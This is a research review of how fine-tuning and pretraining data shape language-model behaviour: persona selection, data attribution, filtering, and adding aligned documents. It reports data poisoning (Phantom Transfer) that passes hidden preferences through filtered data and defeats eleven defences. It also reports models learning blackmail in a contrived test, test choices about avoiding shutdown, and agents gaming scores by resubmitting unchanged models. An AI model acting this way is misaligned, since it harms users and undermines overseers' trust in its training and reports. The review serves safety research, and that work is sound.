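A persona is a bundle of traits that a model expresses together, as if playing one character. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, we ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

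In its strictest form, this makes fine-tuning work like updating a belief on evidence. Each example shifts weight towards the personas most likely to have written it:

new odds of a persona = old odds × (probability of the examples under that persona / probability under the alternatives)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model writes as an assistant persona with weight 0.1 and produces other kinds of text with weight 0.9. The assistant persona uses bold type in 60% of its answers, and the other text uses it in 5%. Overall, the model uses bold in about 11% of its answers (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05).

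Now the developer trains the model on polite, organised and helpful examples that give no evidence about bold type. Together they favour the assistant persona 20 to 1, which raises its odds from 1/9 to 20/9, a weight of 0.69. Bold use rises to 0.69 × 0.60 + 0.31 × 0.05, or 43%.

Looking for the examples responsible would not help much here. Suppose 100 examples each multiplied the odds by about 1.03. Deleting some of them would have the following effect.

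| Training examples | Weight of the assistant persona | Answers with bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 11% |
| All 100 | 0.69 | 43% |
| 90, after deleting 10 | 0.62 | 39% |
| 50, after deleting 50 | 0.33 | 23% |

A counterexample in plain type is evidence against the assistant persona, because such an answer has a probability of 40% under that persona and 95% under the other text. One such example would lower the persona's weight from 0.69 to 0.48 and bold use from 43% to 32%. As a side effect, the model would become less polite and organised, because those traits belong to the same persona.

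Real training can do better than this because it can also change the persona itself. If the assistant's own use of bold fell from 60% to 10% while its weight stayed at 0.69, overall use would fall to 8% and the other traits would remain. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict view, that training only shifts weight between hypotheses, somewhat too strong.

### Is the signal in the personas or in the data?

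Several findings support the persona account. In an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. The model then replied in German when playing Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The account also offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broader harmful behaviour.

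Evidence from activations supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of them.

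Other results fit this account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then reversed itself again. Few human characters would do that. Marks and colleagues attribute it to a model failing to combine conflicting habits. This is plausible, but an account that allows for such exceptions is harder to test.

The rival explanation is that the data do teach the behaviour, in small amounts spread over nearly every example. If the average training answer is slightly more validating than the model's own, thousands of these small differences could add up to a habit. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* offers some of the closest evidence. It ranked 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, by how models answered tens of thousands of questions. It then tried to predict from the training data which values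 would rise or fall. Using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions to using the full set, which suggests that the signal is spread across almost all of the data.

That result also fits the persona account, because if nearly every example weakly favours the same persona, a small sample will reveal it. Comparing two prediction methods distinguishes the accounts better. One method used only the meaning of the text, as represented by a separate model, while the other used the activations of the model about to be trained. The text-only method worked well for broad fine-tuning data, as one would expect if the signal were in the data. For a set of buggy programs, it failed to predict that some safety-related values would fall, while the activation-based method predicted the changes moderately well. The effect of the buggy programs therefore seems to have depended on what the model already associated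 with bad code.

The values also tended to move together, along with the model's general willingness to refuse requests. This pattern looks more like a change of persona than hundreds of separate lessons, but it also means one broad trait may account for much of the successful prediction. The post calls its results somewhat inconclusive.

A change may also involve something narrower than a whole character. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on reactions that followed from a single belief, and the effect spread to situations outside the training data. At least half of the spread remained when the same sentences appeared as another person's thoughts or in other formats. The models' judgements about themselves, a person named in training and someone absent from it all changed by similar amounts. The effect spread only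 when the reactions came from one belief. The models therefore seem to have learned the belief itself, although learning a character who held it could also change their judgements about other people.

Both accounts are probably partly right, and both help explain why Rosser and Lee's filtering of data for Olmo models worked less well than expected. They differ on what would happen if the developer rewrote every training answer to remove validation. If the data carry the signal, the habit should stop growing, but if the examples still suggest a warm, therapist-like assistant, the model may go on telling users that their feelings are valid.

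## Does removing the training examples behind a behaviour remove the behaviour?

Developers can test whether particular training examples cause a behaviour by deleting them and training again. They first score every example by how much it seems to contribute to the behaviour, which is called training data attribution. They then remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain from the same starting model, and compare the result with what happens when they remove random examples instead.

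Rosser and Lee did this with the smaller Olmo 3 model, starting from the version that had finished mid-training but not SFT. To make repeated retraining practical, they used 1% of Olmo 3's SFT data, about 25,000 examples, and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of the whole model. LoRA freezes each weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. They used rank 64, so the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 2 × 64 × 4,096 trainable numbers, about 3% as many as the matrix itself.

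They picked seven behaviours that changed during SFT: using bold type and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, validating feelings, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model's answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

### Four ways to score an example

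The simplest scorer was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which rated each training example from −5 to 5 using the behaviour's rubric. Rosser and Lee also wanted to catch indirect influence, so they told the model to ignore the topic and look for habits such as deferring to the user or avoiding disagreement. They changed only the rubric for each behaviour, and the other instructions suit some behaviours badly, since an answer can be full of bold type, for example, without being deferential.

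A probe needs examples of the behaviour to learn from. The larger Olmo 3 model wrote answers that would score +5 and −5 on the rubric, and Rosser and Lee trained logistic regression to tell the two kinds apart from their activations. A training example x then gets the score

s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the average activation over the example, μ is the average over all training examples, and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The score measures how far the example lies from the average in the direction of the behaviour.

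The activation-shift method compares the model before and after SFT. Let Δh(x) be the average activation for x in the fine-tuned model minus the average in the original. Averaging Δh over prompts that elicit the behaviour, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction v̂. The score is

s(x) = v̂ · Δh(x)

An example scores highly if SFT shifted the model's activations on it in the same way as on those prompts.

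EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, estimates a training example's influence on answers that show the behaviour. It is the only one of the four methods designed to estimate how the example changed the weights.

EK-FAC took about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors, more computing time than any other method, but the judge cost the most money. Retraining took more time and money than the scoring. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) puts the cost of scoring a much larger set of 378,000 preference pairs at about $30 with a finished probe, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a judge.

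### A test with known culprits

Rosser and Lee first tested the methods on the mixture mentioned earlier, in which half of the 12,000 examples gave risky financial advice and produced emergent misalignment. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it scored highest.

| Selection method | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
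| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples, and the model retrained without them gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. The probe left 1,417 bad examples in the data, yet misaligned answers almost disappeared. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation-shift method but left twice as much misalignment, so it matters which bad examples a method removes as well as how many. EK-FAC beat random removal by 1.8 points, which is about one standard error at this sample size and may be noise.

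The judge's task was easy here because reckless financial advice is simple to recognise. Still, the test shows that removing training examples works when a distinct set of them causes the behaviour and the scores can identify that set.

### Ordinary assistant data

On ordinary SFT data, the same methods mostly failed. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples for each behaviour and, in a second round, the top 25%. Targeted removal did not clearly beat random removal in either round, except for refusal. Removing the examples chosen by a probe appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour. The training run had failed to turn it into an assistant, so its low score is not evidence that the probe chose the right examples.

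After Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 training examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. This result is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the original examples (50 out of 25,000) combine "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", and only 1.2% contain the word "feeling".

For the habit of presenting both sides, they also removed examples in stages. The behaviour weakened as the data shrank, but just as fast when they deleted examples at random. With 100 questions per behaviour, these tests could miss a modest effect, but not one as large as the judge achieved with the financial advice.

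Training on narrow subsets of the data gave another reason to doubt that a few examples caused the behaviours. Rosser and Lee retrained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the both-sides framing, though few coding problems can demonstrate either. Bold type and validation were less prominent, and refusal did not increase.

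Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced refusal. Adding the top-ranked 25% of examples to the coding data brought refusal back, and the resulting model refused more than the one trained on everything except the top 10%. The top-ranked examples therefore caused much of the refusal.

Bold text is the simplest behaviour to test because a program can find every instance. Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text in the training data, and the share of answers with bold did not fall. A commenter disputed this result after running a quick replication with Claude, reporting that removing bold from the right data did reduce its use and that the original experiment had changed only the coding examples. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original. The commenter warned that the replication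 might contain subtle errors and that the two sets of questions probably differed.

### Taught by SFT or already there?

Rosser and Lee offer the same two explanations as the previous section: small signals in nearly every example, or an assistant persona that the mid-trained model already has.

Much of the change Rosser and Lee measured came from the model learning to act as an assistant at all. Only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 49% after the short SFT run and 98% for the released Olmo 3 model. They tried counting only the usable answers, and they tried starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," to prompt it to behave like an assistant. Both steps generally brought the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one. The difference vanished for some behaviours, but a sizeable one remained for bold type, refusal and validation.

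In another test, they cut off the released model's answers just before the target behaviour and had both that model and the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model usually produced the behaviour too, except for refusal and validation. SFT therefore seems to have taught those two, but filtering removed only refusal, so validation is the best candidate for a behaviour that SFT teaches through many small signals.

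Mid-training complicates these results because Olmo 3's mid-training data already include an instruction dataset that developers reused for SFT. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated two of the removal tests starting from the model before mid-training, and trained it four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation at 10%. But models with lower behaviour scores were often worse assistants in general, so some of the improvement may have been a side effect of that decline.

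The experiment was also small. With an adapter trained on 1% of the data, the model still gave unusable answers half the time. Full SFT might make particular examples matter more. Another commenter found the post's title misleading, and one of its authors agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining text.

### Where removal worked

Removal has worked better on preference data. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, studied Olmo 2. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter version refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the plain request but often complied when the user added a condition such as "no more than 50 words".

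To find the cause, Goodfire compared two differences between average activations:

behaviour vector = h(answer after preference training) − h(answer before)

pair vector = h(preferred answer) − h(rejected answer)

Goodfire averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts and ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's vector and this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

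| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | None in mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small drop in mathematics |
| Remove data from the worst 4 of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% | None in mathematics |

The probe did better than the judge and the gradient-based method when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than either at the smallest removal size.

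Preference data suit this kind of correction because each pair marks one answer as better. A pair that rewards compliance with a harmful request resembles a mislabelled email, and swapping its answers is enough to turn it into a counterexample. The behaviour also matters. Goodfire was restoring refusal, the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), which presents research by Bhalla and colleagues, describes a way to predict what a model will learn from preference training before the training begins. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned (R² = 0.9). Most of the tests used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. In September 2026 Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, described how Goodfire had traced a loss of safety to individual Dolci pairs. Many of these pairs presented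 a harmful request as fiction and marked the answer that complied as preferred. Changing the data or the training process in response prevented the loss of safety and still improved general ability by a similar amount.

The method also found behaviours that nobody would think to test for. One cluster of preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, and training on these pairs made the model respond enthusiastically to such requests. To check the method, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in the preference data, which led the model to mention goblins in about half of its answers on unrelated topics. Goodfire then used the method to locate the planted data and remove the effect.

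Other habits were harder to correct. Preference training taught the model to offer web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and Goodfire's changes only partly reversed this. The changes also did not fully remove its tendency to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Ai2's account describes Goodfire's own experiments, so it does not independently confirm the results. Goodfire also sells a product based on these methods.

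### Why a cheap probe can compete

The probe's success is puzzling at first, because it ignores how training changes the weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that a probe score can be seen as a rough approximation of influence. Standard influence functions, which work from one particular answer, often pick out examples that merely share words with it. Concept Influence instead estimates the effect of a training example z on a direction v that represents the behaviour:

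I(z) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here f(x) is how far the activation for a test prompt x points along v, and the raised T means that the two lists of numbers on either side are multiplied together and summed, by way of H⁻¹. If one replaces H with the identity matrix, and also ignores how the weights link activations on different inputs, the score depends only on v and on how the loss changes with the activations. That is roughly proportional to

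v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

where a is the activation. Dropping the second term leaves v · a(training answer), which is essentially a probe score. The dropped term does matter, because an answer that the model would have written anyway scores highly without teaching it much.

Full Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to process 1,000 examples, the version with both terms took 142, and the probe score took 57. Kowal and colleagues tested them on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as faulty medical advice or insecure code. Full Concept Influence identified the harmful examples best. The probe score sometimes failed when the training examples looked nothing like the resulting behaviour, as when training on mistakes in mathematics made a model express malice. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of the data sometimes produced a more malicious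 model than training on all of it.

They also tried ordinary assistant data, a collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the full set raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the probe rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. The differences in malice are small on a scale of 0 to 100. Malice also rose with the amount of training data, so some of the reduction may come from using less data.

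Kowal and colleagues chose an older base model for this experiment because a newer one already followed instructions well, which would have obscured what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added. The newer model's ability probably came from mid-training. The older model had more left to learn from SFT, so their result does not conflict with Rosser and Lee's.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

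Deleting training examples can fail to remove a behaviour even when developers have found the right prompts. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines habits that Gemini models acquire during SFT, including doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data and varied only which model had written the answers. Flash picked up both habits from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not from Olmo's original training answers.

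To find which of the 10,000 prompts mattered, they picked out the 734 for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They got the same result for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-playing. Luo and colleagues had found a similar contrast when they tried to make models decline unanswerable questions.

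A likely reason is that, after deletion, the model generalises from its remaining examples to the situations the deleted ones covered. If the remaining examples come from the same teacher, they encourage the same habit. A replacement shows the model a different response in the situations where the habit would appear. For the developer who wants to stop validation, this suggests rewriting the answers to distressed users instead of deleting them.

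Replacing the answers does not work for every behaviour. A third habit, expressing distress when repeatedly told an answer was wrong, weakened when Google DeepMind changed the prompts but depended little on where the answers came from. A few prompts can also have wide effects. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, was enough to increase blackmail. These results are preliminary.

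### Traits that pass through filtered data

In some cases, the training data contain no recognisable sign of the trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. According to Anthropic's summary, a teacher model that liked owls produced sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the peer-reviewed version, reports that the student still acquired the trait when references to it were removed from the data. According to Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning*, the effect also occurred when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

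The effect appeared only when the teacher and the student shared the same base model, and some algebra shows why this helps. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small training step, −εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on text that expresses the trait. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some unrelated input change with its weights. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the original model's by about −εJg. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small step of size η towards those outputs changes its weights by −ηεJᵀJg. The resulting change in the student's loss on the trait text is

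g · (−ηεJᵀJg) = −ηε‖Jg‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so this step never raises the loss on the trait text, and it lowers the loss unless Jg is zero. The student moves towards the trait whatever the input is about. If the student has a different base model, its own g and J replace one g and one J in the formula. The result is then no longer a squared length, so it can be negative.

Shared weights cannot explain Google DeepMind's results, because its teacher and student had different starting weights. Nor can they explain the findings of *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, while answering ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer that a list of patterns or a judge model flagged as related to that subject. Students from several model families still picked up the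 preference. When asked for a favourite, Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 did so 74% of the time, and Gemma 4 did so 6% of the time. None of the three named him after training on clean data. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model, so a preference can pass to a student that is not closely related to its teacher.

Eleven defences applied to the data all failed, including a judge that knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked, and a different model that paraphrased every answer. Auditing the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the same researchers concede that they cannot identify the signal in the data even when they know the subject. When they used steering vectors to produce the teacher's answers, the data were much less effective, even though some of the answers were openly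 biased. This counts against an explanation they had considered, that training simply gives the student a steering vector for the preference.

The signal may still lie in what the examples mean. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five datasets, one clean and four biased, an example came from. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Each example therefore carries a little information about its source, which could add up over thousands of examples. In the comments on Rosser and Lee's post, one of the *Phantom Transfer* researchers suggested that the data strengthen a persona that happens to like Catholicism. One of the post's authors suspected instead that an expert on Catholicism would notice a slight bias in every document.

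Students do not inherit all of their teacher's behaviours. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions, but its students stayed at the level of the original model. The study comes from a company that sells financial models and therefore has an interest in the result. Financial questions also give a student few chances to observe censorship. By contrast, Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained students on a teacher that favoured gambles and made excuses for breaking a rule against them. The students learned to make such excuses even from dilemmas that allowed either choice.

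Scoring examples one at a time has a further limit, because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating, with a prompt that asked for it. When tested with that prompt, the model was misaligned about 7% of the time, much like the untrained model. When they added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data involved cheating, the rate rose to 16%. They argue that the contrast teaches the model to link misalignment with the prompt. A filter that scored the cheating examples by their effect without the clean ones would have passed them as harmless.

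In November 2026 Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, used the *Phantom Transfer* data to test whether better attribution could find the hidden signal. They report that a method called GradDiff can identify the planted trait even when the trait is not specified in advance. The detailed figures come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model, so they need checking against the original. The summary describes an experiment with 4,000 biased answers, each paired with a clean version. Replacing 1% of the biased answers with their clean versions had the following effect on how often the student mentioned the subject.

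| Method for choosing the 1% | Mentions of the subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random | 61% |
| Judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

MAGIC avoids the local approximation behind influence functions. It saves the model at every training step, then works backwards through the whole run to calculate how each example affected the final result, according to Bergson's software documentation, *MAGIC Attribution*. SwapMagic is Rosser and colleagues' new method. If the figures are right, about 40 well-chosen answers out of 4,000 accounted for roughly half of the effect, so a signal that a judge can barely detect may still be concentrated in a few answers.

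The methods were slow and expensive to run. Barlark reports that the researchers consider *Phantom Transfer* an unrealistically favourable test. It includes a clean version of every answer, which a developer with ordinary data would first have to write.

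## When does changing the training data work?

Filtering ordinary assistant data mostly failed because the target behaviours did not depend on a small, recognisable set of examples. Knowledge of a specialised subject often does depend on such a set, so a developer can use a program to find and remove those examples before training.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens.

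Medical content often appears inside other documents. One page in the data praises a hydroponic farm for saving water and mentions salmonella in passing. A document filter must keep or delete the whole page, whereas a token filter can remove just the few medical words.

To label tokens, Rathi and Radford ran a sample of text through an existing model and a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, many of which people can interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it covered phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling all the pretraining text this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used that instead.

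Suppose a page contains the sentence "She had to insert the catheter before lunch." In loss masking, the model reads the sentence and assigns a probability to each next token as usual, but the training program leaves the medical tokens out of the loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. This sentence therefore never trains the model to write "catheter". The model can still use the word to predict what comes next, so it may learn something about catheters. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder before the model reads the text, but this makes the sentence less coherent.

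| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | The whole sentence | Every token |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every token except "insert the catheter" |
| Token removal | The sentence with placeholders for "insert the catheter" | Every token except "insert the catheter" |
| Document filtering | Nothing if the classifier calls the page medical, otherwise everything | Nothing or every token |

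Token filtering did less damage to a model's ability in biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. Both methods had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal made the model so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

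On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. When asked about common health problems, they produced statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. Medical knowledge was also fairly hard to restore through fine-tuning. To recover normal performance on medical text, the largest token-removal model needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning text as a model that had undergone unlearning after pretraining.

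These results are consistent with the experiment in which models still learned most facts after Sindlinger and colleagues had deleted the sentences that stated them. Those models were still trained on plenty of related text, whereas Rathi and Radford removed almost everything about the subject, including most of the indirect evidence.

Even a small increase in labelling errors made token filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by also removing tokens that are only possibly medical, but this makes the model worse at everything else. Larger models might also learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, but these experiments were too small to test this.

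### Filtering text about weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version sent some of these documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, and the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

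Anyone who downloads an open model can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. However, they could answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could still use information it had never learned.

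*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect. Filtering lowered a model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. This cut the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, with no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities. The score could not have fallen far, because the unfiltered model did little better than guessing.

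Choosing a filter was also difficult. A large language model following written instructions did best of the classifiers in preliminary tests. But when the researchers used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. The preliminary tests used documents written by a language model, which may have differed too much from real web pages.

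### When a model needs to see bad examples

Developers also filter out toxic (insulting, threatening or obscene) text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on data filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filters made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task. Most question-answering scores fell too, perhaps partly because the models had less data to learn from. Models recognised toxicity best when the filter instead removed the least toxic pages.

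A model that recognises toxic text poorly might be harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained Olmo models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of test prompts.

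| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model that had seen toxic text started out more toxic than the other model but ended up less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues attribute this to reduced overlap between the direction for toxicity and those for other features, which should make toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. In very small transformers, they found that a feature's direction overlapped less with others when the feature appeared more often in training. Probes also detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the Olmo model trained with 4chan posts. With steering, however, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic data and rose again beyond that.

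Rathi and Radford checked whether removing medical content from the training data caused the same problem. They trained chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

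One suggested explanation is that a model never trained on medical words can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This wouldn't work for toxic remarks, because they consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless text. A further test supports this explanation: probes separated medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in filtered models they were worse at separating neurology from infectious diseases, since both were unfamiliar. Document filtering leaves stray medical words in other pages, which may make it harder for the model to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text.

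O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, and tendencies such as toxicity, which need no particular knowledge. Validating feelings seems more like a tendency. If a developer filtered examples of it out of the pretraining text, the model might still learn the habit from other sympathetic writing and be harder to correct afterwards.

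### Adding good examples to pretraining

A developer can add good examples instead of removing bad ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They suspected that a model learns how an AI assistant behaves partly from stories and articles about AI, many of which describe systems that deceive people or seize power. To test this, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI.

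Their test questions describe a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offer two actions. The aligned action follows the developers' intentions, while the misaligned one serves goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503, the researchers had language models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations.

| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
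|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Remove most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Add documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Add documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about aligned AI had more effect than removing text about AI, although the filter removed about 9% of the data and the new documents made up only about 1%. This may be because many of the new documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered text contains few examples of how an AI should handle such a choice.

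The difference persisted after SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with the added aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The documents also worked when added late in training. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1%, before SFT, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% from using about ten times as many throughout.

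Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. It also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting well over a long task.

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unchanged data. This resembles the findings on toxic text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

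### Searching for a fix

Developers often do not know in advance which examples to add. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods and data that would reduce ten measurable faults, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

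For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes, looked at its scores and tried again. The agents could change the training data or how the model learned from it, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

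share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent had to improve on every test to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

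For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test they had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the faults in longer conversations. But when agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so a search like this needs several different measures of the same fault.

Most methods trained the model on selected examples of its own output. To reduce sycophancy, for example, 98% of them used the model's own answers that did not give in to the user. Using more examples did not improve the scores. One comparison suggested that how the model learned from the examples mattered more than which examples were chosen.

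The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each search kept the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported method.

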